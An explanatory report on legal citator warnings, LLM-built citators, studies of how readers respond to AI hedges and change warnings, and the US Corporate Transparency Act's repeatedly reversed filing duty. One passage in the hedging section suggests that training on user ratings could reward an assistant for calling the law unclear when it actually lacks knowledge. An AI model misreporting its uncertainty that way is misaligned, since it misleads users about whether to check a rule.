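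The "At Risk" alert works much like KeyCite's Overruling Risk icon. It appears on a case that cited an earlier case, positively or neutrally, for a point of law that a later case overruled or abrogated (overruled in effect without saying so). Limiting the alert to positive and neutral citations makes sense, because a decision that rejected the earlier case isn't weakened when that case is overruled.

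LexisNexis (2025) announced that it had built the alert into Protégé, its AI assistant, and into the lists of search results in Lexis+ AI. The alert includes an orange indicator and a brief explanation of why the case is at risk. LexisNexis did not promise in the announcement that the assistant's answer would also mention the risk, so the answer may state a rule without qualification while the warning appears beside the citation.

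Small design choices can affect whether a reader sees a warning about a case. In LexisNexis' *Shepard's® Enhancements* (2021), the alert appeared to the right of the case name, and users had to click for the reason. It appeared in downloaded documents only if the user chose to include it. According to LexisNexis, signals in a delivered report also stay as they were on the day of delivery.

Both companies now also mark citations that may themselves be wrong. KeyCite puts a red U next to a citation that it cannot verify or that contains potential errors. LawNext (2026) reported that LexisNexis added markers in May 2026 for citations that it cannot match to its own sources. These marks indicate possible errors by the person or program that wrote the document, so a verified citation can still lead to a statute that expires next month.

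### How accurate the symbols are

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the best-known independent test of citators in the *Law Library Journal* in 2018. He collected 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had recorded that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. He then read the opinions to check whether it had. A citator failed if it omitted a negative treatment, labelled it positive or neutral, or labelled it negative but described it wrongly. Legal Tech Monitor reports overall failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

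All three services recorded negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 pairs, or 15%. Some of the disagreement came from services flagging harmless citations, which wastes a lawyer's time but does little other damage. The more serious errors were in how the services described negative treatment. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator described at least one of these overrulings as something milder, and one did so for three of the four, according to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019). Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but overruling is the treatment a citator most needs to report correctly.

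Hellyer's method could not detect a negative treatment that all three services had missed, so the true share of missed treatments may be higher. But many of the omissions involved unpublished opinions, which tend to matter less to lawyers. The study is also eight years old, and the services have changed since. Even so, it suggests that a citator's symbol should come with a confidence figure, which none of the three services displays.

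The vendors' recent comparisons do little to update these results. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) compared the symbols on the first 1,000 cases that appeared in both databases in a search for "admissibility of evidence". Shepard's had a signal on 98.7% of them, while KeyCite had no flag on 77.3%. But 72.1% of the cases had a green or blue Shepard's signal, neither of which is a warning.

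Shepard's marked 2.6% of cases as no longer good law, and KeyCite marked 2.4%. They may not have marked the same cases, and LexisNexis didn't check whether either service was right. Its comparison also has no category for KeyCite's blue-striped flag or Overruling Risk icon. Thomson Reuters has a comparison that favours its own product. Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms* compares KeyCite's range of flags with a rival citator from Clio but reports no error rate for either.

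A smaller test, also by an interested party, suggests that citators still disagree. Filevine, a legal software company that launched its own citator in 2026, looked up one case on Westlaw and Lexis and counted the negative treatments in reported opinions. Westlaw listed 28 and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%.

### Citators built on language models

Publishers have traditionally paid lawyers to read new decisions and classify each citation. A language model could do this for much less, which would make a free citator possible. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener, is building one.

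*Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes the project's first test, which combined 149 decisions that the US Supreme Court had overruled with randomly chosen others to make about 1,000 records. Software located each mention of the earlier case and gave a model the six sentences before and after it. The model then judged whether the later opinion overruled the earlier one and rated its confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of the overrulings. Only Mistral Large had a precision above 80%, meaning that fewer than one in five of the overrulings it flagged were false.

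False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, because overrulings are much rarer there. Suppose 15% of the records in a test are overrulings, and a model finds 90% of them, with 80% of its alarms correct. It then wrongly flags about 4% of the other records. If only 1% of 1,000 records were overrulings, the same model would raise about 9 correct alarms and 39 false ones. The models in this test are old, but even a newer one with a much lower error rate would have a larger share of false alarms when overrulings are rarer.

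*Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) describes a more careful plan for showing doubt than that of the commercial services. At least two legal experts read each citation, and a third decides if they disagree. The label "Ambiguous" is for citations on which even the experts could not reach consensus, while "Unverifiable" is for those the model cannot classify confidently or for which it lacks solid evidence. The labels distinguish ambiguity in the text from uncertainty in the model. Neither covers future rulings, since the project classifies only what courts have already done.

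*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested newer models on 239 of Hellyer's pairs, leaving out those on which reasonable experts might disagree. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7%. These figures are less impressive than they look because 156 of the 239 pairs were limited or distinguished cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 65% of the time on the broad categories.

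Gemini missed 9 of the 30 precedents that a court had invalidated. GPT-5-mini never correctly identified a reversal, though the sample contained only two. Both models have successors that may do better, but an assistant using either of the tested models would sometimes have presented precedents that were no longer good law as merely limited.

Users of Filevine's citator highlight the passage they want to rely on instead of looking up a whole case. The system follows citations but also searches for opinions with similar reasoning, and language models describe any conflicts. It can therefore find contradictory decisions that don't cite each other, which a traditional citator cannot do. The company told Legal Tech Monitor that a lawyer who checks one passage might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another point. The system's collection didn't yet include statutes or regulations,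 so it couldn't have helped with most of the changes described so far.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for lawyers who represent people unable to pay. Its developers left out a general search of case law because they judged current methods too unreliable for telling which opinions were still good law. The tool instead searches past briefs, internal documents and public directives, which include alerts colleagues have written about overturned cases.

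### Free official sources

People without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can often read statutes on a government website. The United Kingdom's legislation.gov.uk, which the National Archives runs, distinguishes fairly well between text that may be wrong now and text that may change later. One message appears when editors have not yet applied some outstanding changes, so the displayed text may be out of date and the reader has to look up the amending law. Another appears when there are changes that may come into force at a future date, so the displayed text can be correct but due for replacement. The site also labels provisions that are not yet in force as "prospective".

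The word "may" matters because British acts often let ministers choose when a provision starts. Parliament passed the Easter Act in 1928 to fix the date of Easter within a narrow range, but no government has brought it into force. An enacted amendment without a start date is therefore more like a pending change than a scheduled one. The site's record of changes covers only enacted legislation, so readers have to look for bills on Parliament's website.

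EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, offers consolidated texts that combine a law with its later amendments. Each version has a date, and a notice says that the text is for documentation only and has no legal effect. The authentic versions are in the EU's Official Journal. A proposal from the European Commission doesn't alter the consolidated text, but EUR-Lex tracks each proposal through the legislative process on separate pages. An assistant that retrieves only the consolidated text would miss those pages.

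Even an official label such as "in force" can mislead. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entered into force on 24 May 2016 but applied only from 25 May 2018. During those two years, a business that read that the regulation was in force could have wrongly concluded that it already had to comply. Both dates are in the regulation's last article, which an assistant might not retrieve for a question about consent, for example.

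Government assistants depend on how officials maintain their source material. In 2022, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies show when their automated legal guidance tools were last updated and be open about the tools' limits where the law is unclear or unsettled. The update date shows roughly how current a tool is, but even a newly updated tool may omit a bill that is about to be voted on. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, composes its answers from published guidance. Such an assistant can mention a coming change only if the guidance includes it, and guidance mostly explains current rules.

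### From a symbol to a sentence

An assistant that finds a flagged source has to describe the flag or leave it out. Describing it accurately is harder than it seems, and even the vendors get it wrong. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite status flags*, a simplified help page, explains the Overruling Risk icon with "Your case is overruled", although the icon is for cases that no court has expressly overruled. LexisNexis' *Shepard's® At Risk on Lexis+* describes its equivalent as showing whether a case is "at risk of being overruled", which sounds like a prediction about a future ruling rather than a present doubt about the case.

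A yellow flag on a statute leaves even more room for error. Suppose a state limits rental deposits to two months' rent, and the statute has a yellow flag because a bill would lower the limit to one month. An assistant might write any of these:

- "The limit is two months' rent." This is correct, but the pending change has disappeared.
- "The limit is two months' rent, though the statute's validity is in question." This is false, and it might lead a landlord to ignore a valid limit.
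- "The limit is two months' rent. A bill now before the legislature would lower it to one." This tells the reader both what the rule is and what to watch.

The assistant can write the last version only if it receives the reason for the flag as well as the colour. Otherwise, it has to guess the reason. Developers partly control what it receives. Midpage, which supplies citator data to other companies' software, sorts treatments of a case into "Negative", "Caution" and "Neutral". It can also return a detailed explanation and a supporting quotation, but only if the developer's program requests the detailed treatments.

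A missing flag is just as easy to misreport. Paxton, a legal AI assistant, warns users that a missing badge means only that it did not flag the case, not that anyone has confirmed the case as good law. An assistant that reported a missing badge as "this is still good law" would add an assurance that the citator did not provide.

Lawyers can in principle find a warning that the answer leaves out by opening the citation, but they don't always do so. Demir describes a case that a federal court dealt with in October 2026, in which the person who wrote the filings had relied on statements of law from Westlaw's AI tool and admitted to not checking them. A tenant or small-business owner using a general chatbot may have no citator, so they usually won't see a warning unless the answer includes it.

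## How readers respond to hedges and change warnings

An assistant can add two kinds of caution to an answer. A *hedge* is wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to a statement, such as "I'm not sure, but". A *change warning* is a statement that the answer is correct today but lawmakers or courts may change the rule. In response to either one, a reader may rely on the answer less, check it, or ignore the caution. Researchers have studied hedges much more than change warnings.

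### When relying less is a mistake

A hedge does not help a reader who then rejects a correct answer, such as a tenant who is rightly told "I'm not sure, but you must object in a signed letter" and sends an email instead. Researchers therefore look for *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured it by asking people a question, showing them an AI's advice and asking again. They counted only the cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer, because otherwise there was no choice to make. Their main score is:

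**appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed ÷ share of unhelpful advice followed**

A ratio of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether or not it helps. If people follow 80 of 100 helpful pieces of advice and 60 of 100 unhelpful ones, the ratio is 1.33. If a warning cuts these numbers to 40 and 30, reliance halves but the ratio is unchanged. The warning prevents 30 mistakes, but it also leads people to reject 40 pieces of advice that would have helped them.

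The right response to a change warning is to follow the current rule now and check it again before acting later. The German tenant, warned in November 2024, should still have signed a letter sent in December but checked the rule again before objecting in February. Researchers who measure only trust in the answer would miss whether readers check again. They might even count the warning as effective because it made people doubt a correct rule.

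### Hedges in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

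| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the group that saw plain answers on all four measures, while the group that saw general hedges did not differ significantly from the plain-answer group on any. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the system, so the results give only limited support for the conclusion that first-person hedges work better than general ones.

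Both hedges also lowered readers' accuracy when the AI was right, from 92.2% to 89.2% with a first-person hedge and from 94.8% to 83.1% with a general one. When the AI was wrong, the first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and the general hedge raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%.

First-person hedges may also have made people warier of answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, readers in the group shown first-person hedges were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for readers who never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, frequent hedges reduce trust in the whole system as well as in the hedged answer.

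Some readers checked more when an answer was hedged. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of other answers. Reports of checking are not fully reliable, though. Participants with access to the AI said they had used their own reading of its linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some had probably read only the link titles.

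The search engine's low accuracy makes the hedges look more useful than they would be with a better system. The figures for general hedges imply that, with an AI that is right half the time, readers answer correctly 65.6% of the time when it hedges and 63.8% when it doesn't. If readers reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly 79.6% of the time with a randomly placed hedge and 88.6% without one. For first-person hedges, the figures would be 85.5% and 87.3%. Placing hedges on incorrect answers therefore matters more when the assistant is more accurate.

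Models don't yet place hedges very well. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of hedges to convert a model's wording into confidence scores in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* On difficult factual questions, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.48. Telling it to hedge when uncertain reduced this to 0.34, which is still large.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing conclusions

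Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two kinds of task. Two questions tested logical reasoning and came from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. In the other two, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Everyone answered alone first and then saw advice from GPT-4o in one of four forms:

- plain advice
- the same advice with a disclaimer, which told people to "verify this information" and said that the model might not know their full situation
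- advice with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it

Right and wrong advice were equally common on the LSAT questions, with these results:

| | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
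| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three interventions reduced the share of unhelpful advice that people followed, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. The evidence for that improvement is weak because the p-value was 0.04 and Bo and colleagues did not use the stricter threshold that correcting for several interventions would require. On the jar questions, no intervention significantly improved the ratio.

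Surprisingly, an identical disclaimer on every answer helped people tell good advice from bad, possibly by prompting them to reread the argument. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a careful reader can find the flaw in bad advice. But a tenant cannot tell from an answer's wording whether the deadline is two months or three. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out questions that depend on specialist knowledge, so their result may not carry over to legal information.

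Each person also saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. Readers would be especially likely to ignore "Laws may change" if it ended every legal answer, because most rules that people ask about will not change before they act.

Readers may not notice when they have relied on the wrong answer. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because their confidence rose less after following bad advice from the AI than after following good advice.

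### Willingness to act on legal advice

A developer might worry that users will prefer a rival assistant that never hedges. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this for law. It reports three experiments with 288 people in the United Kingdom. The experiments used 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o had answered all 18, and three specialist lawyers had each answered the questions in their own field.

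In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 whether they would feel confident acting on the advice. Those who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. People who knew the source showed no significant preference, with averages of 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers. In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two apart and did only slightly better than chance.

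Schneiders and colleagues suggest that lawyers tend to hedge and present both sides, while language models often sound overconfident. Their experiments don't test whether this difference explains the results. ChatGPT's answers were also shorter, averaging 124 words compared with the lawyers' 170, and used more complex language, which readers may have taken for expertise. ChatGPT sometimes hedged too. When a tenant asked about a landlord who had orally allowed a dog despite a "no pets" clause, it said the outcome depended on the specifics of the agreement and the law.

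The researchers also did not assess whether the advice was correct, so a higher rating may or may not mean over-reliance. In one case, a homeowner asked about a council that had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. ChatGPT's advice is simpler to follow, but a homeowner who follows it could give up a fence that the law allows.

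### How much doubt a hedge conveys

Readers also disagree about how much doubt a given word expresses. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common. Readers could therefore think a change is more likely when "Parliament may possibly change this" refers to a tax threshold than when it refers to a constitutional clause, even if the assistant intended the same probability.

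In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked speakers of seven languages to read answers with hedges written by GPT-5 mini. For each answer, readers gave the lowest and highest confidence that the wording suggested. The average range was 39% to 61% in English and 39% to 68% in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest wording than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. A developer who translates a hedge word for word may therefore convey a different level of doubt.

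Each language had at most ten readers, and the researchers excluded people whose ratings differed sharply from the intended level. This removes careless readers but may also remove people who sincerely understood a hedge differently. Tao and colleagues screened even more strictly, keeping only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, mostly by discarding those far from the average. Ordinary readers probably disagree more than either dataset shows.

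A percentage avoids this problem, but readers still need to know whether it refers to the answer or to the rule's future.

### "I am 80% sure" and "there is an 80% chance"

English already has a rough way to mark that difference. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) links speakers' choice of words to whether their uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from chance. Speakers tend to use "sure", "confident" and "certain" for facts that someone could know, and "chance", "probability" and "likelihood" for events that could turn out either way.

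*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan. Obama was not certain that Osama bin Laden lived there and called it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden either lived there or didn't, and better intelligence could have settled the question, but whether the raid would go well depended on events that had not happened yet.

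An assistant may be unsure what a rule says now or whether it will change, and these doubts call for different wording. "I'm 80% sure that the deposit limit is two months' rent" expresses doubt about a fact that the reader can look up. "There is an 80% chance that the limit will stay the same this year" expresses doubt about what the legislature will do. Saying "there is an 80% chance that the limit is two months' rent" would sound as if the present limit depended on luck.

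This is a tendency rather than a rule, since people also say "I'm 80% sure the bill will pass". The explanations that Kim and colleagues collected suggest that readers pick up the difference only in part. They asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty:

| | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had found conflicting or unreliable information, or the question was hard | 41.3% | 51.5% |
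| The AI itself had limitations | 20.7% | 7.4% |

The phrase "I'm not sure" made people more likely to blame the AI, but twice as many still blamed the question or the sources. This difference matters in law because a reader who thinks the AI doesn't know the rule can look it up, while one who thinks the law is unsettled may not bother.

People also seem to prefer the general form. Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people accept "It is uncertain" more readily than "I am uncertain" from someone making a decision. Løhre and Teigen (2023) suggest that "I am uncertain" may seem worse because it signals a lack of knowledge. People were also less willing to use the AI with first-person hedges, which fits this pattern. This preference could create a bad incentive for developers who train assistants on users' ratings, because "the law is unclear"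 may get better ratings than "I don't know this rule" even when the law is clear.

Models also struggle to put likelihood and uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions, each with a likelihood and an amount of uncertainty around it. The models chose one phrase for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers checked whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. All the models had trouble, and they did substantially worse on uncertainty than on likelihood, even when the prompt included the exact figures.

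Most of the nine models were small, although GPT-5.4 was among them. The result suggests that a model might be fairly good at judging when to call a bill "likely" to pass but less reliable at saying how firm that forecast is. A developer could avoid part of the problem by having ordinary software choose the phrase from the number.

### A notice that results are changing

The experiment closest to a test of change warnings is about search results on Covid-19. It is the third of three experiments in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024), and it compared two notices at the top of a results page.

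In August 2022, 1,200 people in the United States each saw a page of ten search results for one of three questions on which medical sources disagreed: whether animals spread Covid, whether wearing two masks helps, and how immunity from infection compares with immunity from vaccination. The researchers paired the text of each result with the name of an unfamiliar website. For half the participants, they also replaced the third result with an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that Covid is a hoax.

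A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw one that Google uses, which says that the results are changing quickly. The rest saw one the researchers wrote, which said that the sources' reputations were unknown. The same smaller text under both notices said that reliable sources can take time to appear. Participants clicked the result they would choose, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that one result came from a trustworthy source.

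Accurate results scored 2.72 on average without a notice and 2.47 with the notice about source reputation. This drop was small, since the type of notice explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Google's notice had no significant effect. Too few people rated a false result to show whether either notice reduced trust in falsehoods.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues call the drop a possible backfire because the notice made people trust accurate information less. They add that the reaction may have been rational. The notice described the sources' reputation as unknown, and the website names were unfamiliar.

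Google's notice had no effect, which is the more interesting result for change warnings. Readers may have reasoned that information can change quickly and still come from a good source. If so, an assistant could warn of change without making people doubt a correct answer. Readers may instead have ignored the notice, in which case a change warning would neither help nor harm.

The reputation notice is some evidence against the second explanation. It appeared in the same place and the same smaller text as Google's notice, and it affected the ratings, so at least some people read notices there. But they may have skipped Google's notice because they had seen it before or because it was vague. The article does not report any check of whether participants noticed either one.

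People usually click on results near the top of a page, and this preference was stronger among those who saw Google's notice than among those who saw the reputation notice. But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no notice, so the clicks don't show that Google's notice changed anyone's behaviour.

A third possible explanation is that readers were rating the source, and a notice that results are changing is weak evidence of whether a website is trustworthy. Readers could have kept their rating the same while doubting that the information would last. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Each average had a margin of error of 0.12, so the margin for a difference between two groups was about 0.17, and a real drop of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected.

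Google's notice also differs from a legal change warning because it doesn't specify what might change or when. Its smaller text suggests that reliable information may not be available yet, which gives readers reason to doubt the current results. A legal warning such as "A bill now before the legislature would lower the limit to one month" identifies a specific event without casting doubt on the current rule. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that readers can separate doubt about what the rule is now from doubt about whether it will change.

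A limited search found no study that varies an assistant's confidence and the likelihood of change separately in legal answers. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people a rule in one of four versions: plain, with a hedge, with a change warning, or with both. If readers keep the two ideas apart, their responses should look like this:

| | Effect of a hedge | Effect of a change warning |
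|---|---|---|
| Belief that the rule is right today | Falls | Stays the same |
| Checking the rule before acting today | Rises | Stays the same |
| Checking again before acting in three months | Changes little | Rises |

If readers treat every warning as general doubt, the change warning would also lower their belief in today's rule. If they ignore it, the last column would not change. The researchers would need to ask whether people noticed the warning. Kim and colleagues' participants reported reading sources far more often than they clicked on them, so the researchers should also record whether people open the source, and invite them back three months later to see who checks again.

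## What happens when a rule presented as fixed then changes

*False stability* is the impression a correct answer can give that a rule will stay the same, when there is good reason to expect it to change. A filing requirement for small American companies shows the harm this impression can do, because the correct answer about it changed five times in under four months.

### A duty that came and went

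The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, requires many companies to tell FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, who owns or controls them. FinCEN's rule took effect at the start of 2024 and gave existing companies until 1 January 2025 to file. These dates and most of the later ones appear in FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

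The table follows an ordinary company that was formed in the United States before 2024, has not yet filed, and has not joined any lawsuit. The last column is an inference about what would be sensible for the company to do.

| Dates | What began the period | Did the company have to file? | What it could sensibly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2 December 2024 | FinCEN's rule took effect | Yes, by 1 January 2025 | Prepare the report and file before New Year |
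| 3–22 December | A federal court in Texas suspended the duty nationwide | No | Keep the details ready |
| 23–25 December | An appeal panel lifted the suspension | Yes, by 13 January | Plan to file in early January, and check again first |
| 26 December – 17 February 2025 | A second appeal panel restored the suspension | No | Keep the details ready |
| 18 February – 25 March | The last nationwide court order against the duty lapsed | Yes, by 21 March, but without penalties from 27 February | Prepare, and wait for the update FinCEN had promised |
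| From 26 March 2025 | FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States | No | Nothing |

The duty was in force on 39 of the 113 days from 3 December to 25 March. An assistant that always answered "yes, you have to file" would have been wrong on the other 74 days.

The current answer was still easy to find. After the first order, FinCEN announced in an alert, quoted by the accountants' society NYSSCPA, that companies did not have to file and would not be liable for failing to. On 23 December, FinCEN told them they were "once again required" to file. Three days later, a different panel of the same appeal court reversed that result to "preserve the constitutional status quo" while it considered the case, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Top Cop Shop, Inc. v. Garland* (2024).

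An assistant that checked FinCEN's website each day could therefore have been almost certain of the current rule, even though that rule was unlikely to last another month. The rule kept changing because it was unsettled whether Congress had the power to pass the Act. A court in Alabama had decided in March 2024 that it did not, but three other federal courts had since refused to block the Act, according to FinCEN (2025).

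On 23 January 2025 the US Supreme Court lifted the suspension in the best-known lawsuit, in an order that Business Law Today's *The Corporate Transparency Act Is Still on Pause, but Less So* reproduces. Filing remained voluntary because another judge in Texas had issued a separate nationwide order on 7 January, as Current Federal Tax Developments' *Despite Supreme Court’s Action on Texas Top Cop Shop, Inc* points out. A company that followed only the best-known lawsuit might have wrongly concluded that it had to file. The duty returned only when the second judge put the 7 January order on hold, and FinCEN (2025) then set the March deadline.

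The law and its enforcement also differed. On 2 March the Treasury Department (2025) promised not to penalise American companies, even after it changed the rule. Legally, a company that had not filed was still late from 22 to 25 March, because the exemption only took effect on 26 March. An assistant that told a company on 10 March "you don't have to file" would have been wrong about the law, but the error would probably have cost the company nothing.

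### The exemption since then

The March 2025 exemption was an interim rule, which FinCEN said it would finalise that year. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on 11 August 2026. By then the exemption covered more than 99% of the entities that once had to report, according to a government audit that Holland & Knight (2026) summarise.

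"Permanently" distinguishes the final rule from an interim one, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the duty to report will never return. Seventy-seven days later, 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down both rules. American companies remain exempt for now but may have to report again if the states win, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

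Lawyers had anticipated this. In March 2025, Cadwalader warned in *US Treasury Department Suspends Enforcement of Corporate Transparency Act* that someone might challenge the new policy in court or that a later president might reverse it. When the final rule appeared, Butler Snow wrote in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that domestic companies had "not necessarily" heard the last of the Act. Both firms stated the current position without casting doubt on it.

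Some pending changes would not affect a company's answer. The bills that Holland & Knight describe would have FinCEN delete information about Americans, which is consistent with the exemption. A warning that mentioned only "pending legislation and litigation" would obscure that the lawsuit is the main threat to the exemption.

The final rule took effect on publication, 14 August, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concludes in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the law required a 60-day delay. This makes no difference to most small companies, because the interim rule already exempted them. It may matter for the few exemptions that the final rule added, whose status between 14 August and 13 October is open to argument.

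### Money and information that companies cannot get back

A company that filed in November 2024 followed the law, but four months later it no longer needed the report. FinCEN estimated in its March 2025 rule that a first report costs about $82 on average for a company with a simple structure and about $2,593 for one with a complex structure. It had expected first-year costs of $22.7 billion across all companies, and estimated that about 40% of that, or roughly $9 billion, had already accrued.

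Only part of that sum can count as a cost of presenting the rule as fixed. Companies formed during 2024 had 90 days to file and could not lawfully wait for the courts, and many older companies would have filed anyway to be safe. The figure also comes from FinCEN's model of labour costs rather than a survey of what companies spent.

For a company that could wait, a warning that the rule might change was worth more if the report was expensive. If there was a 20% chance that the duty would disappear before the deadline, waiting would save the simple company $16 on average and the complex one about $519. Failure to comply could lead to fines and imprisonment, so even a small risk of forgetting the deadline would outweigh $16. The complex company had more reason to wait, provided it kept the report ready.

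In *Corporate Transparency Act* (2024), published on 11 November, the law firm BCLP advised against waiting and described the litigation as "not likely to change end-of-year filing dates". The first nationwide suspension came 22 days later. The advice did not create false stability, because BCLP told readers about the lawsuits and gave a forecast. That forecast may have been reasonable, since the only successful challenge until then had protected just the plaintiffs and members of the plaintiff association.

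About fourteen cases were pending. If each had had an independent 5% chance of producing a nationwide order before New Year, the chance of at least one order would have been 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The cases were not independent because they raised similar constitutional questions, so the combined chance would have been lower at the same 5% each. Even so, a reader who judged each lawsuit separately would have underestimated the risk of a nationwide order.

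Filing also gave the government personal information about owners, including images of identity documents. In Thomson Reuters' *Reading the Tea Leaves*, one practitioner said there had been over 10 million filings and asked whether the data would stay in FinCEN's database forever. FinCEN now plans to delete what Americans reported, but the states have asked the court to stop the deletion, and Sidley could not tell whether it had begun.

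Contracts can also depend on a rule staying in force, as in this hypothetical example. FinCEN had expected companies to spend $2.3 billion a year updating their reports after the first year, so an accountant might reasonably have sold a client a year of updates for a flat fee in November 2024. From 26 March 2025, there was nothing to update. Unless the contract provided for a refund if the law changed, the client would have paid for at least seven months of a service it did not need. A client who knew about the lawsuits could have asked for such a clause or paid by the month.

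### Missed deadlines and saved answers

Presenting a changeable rule as fixed can also make people act too late. A company that learned on 10 December that it did not have to file would have been wrong to rely on that answer on 24 December. FinCEN had given most companies 21 days, over the holidays, to meet the new deadline. OPE+'s *BOI Reporting on hold, again* (2025) quotes a lawyer for a small-business federation who called the next reversal "a welcome sigh of relief" for companies that had heard that same week that they had to file urgently.

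That reversal spared any company that had missed the news, as did the February announcement that penalties would not apply. But the March exemption did not cover foreign companies registered in the United States, and most of them had to file by 25 April. A Canadian company that had saved the answer "filing is voluntary" in January and never checked again would have missed its deadline.

The length of notice suggests how often a company needed to check for new deadlines. FinCEN gave 21 days in December and 31 in February, so a company that checked every two weeks would have learned of both deadlines with at least a week to spare, while one that checked every two months could have missed either. In March, Venable (2025) similarly recommended that companies stay ready to file and monitor "this ever-fluid situation".

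Saved answers are especially risky when they come from a trustworthy source. The Bradford Tax Institute's website has a copy of FinCEN's page from late December, in which FinCEN told companies to file by 13 January. A Penn State law website has a copy from early January, in which FinCEN told companies they didn't have to file. Both copies were accurate when made and are in FinCEN's own words. An assistant that searches for an official statement could find either.

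Flagler News Weekly's *Small Biz Alert* also reprinted the December text, including the January deadline, which was in force for only three days. The text opens by mentioning the court decision of 23 December, so a careful reader can tell which period it applies to. An assistant that condensed it to "companies formed before 2024 must file by 13 January" would leave out the mention of the decision that makes this possible.

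A dated correction works better. BakerHostetler's *CTA Back in Effect* (2025) stated on 20 February that most companies had to file by 21 March. The firm later added a note at the top, dated 26 March, saying that American companies were now exempt. A chatbot provider cannot add such a note to an answer that a user has copied into an email or a compliance checklist.

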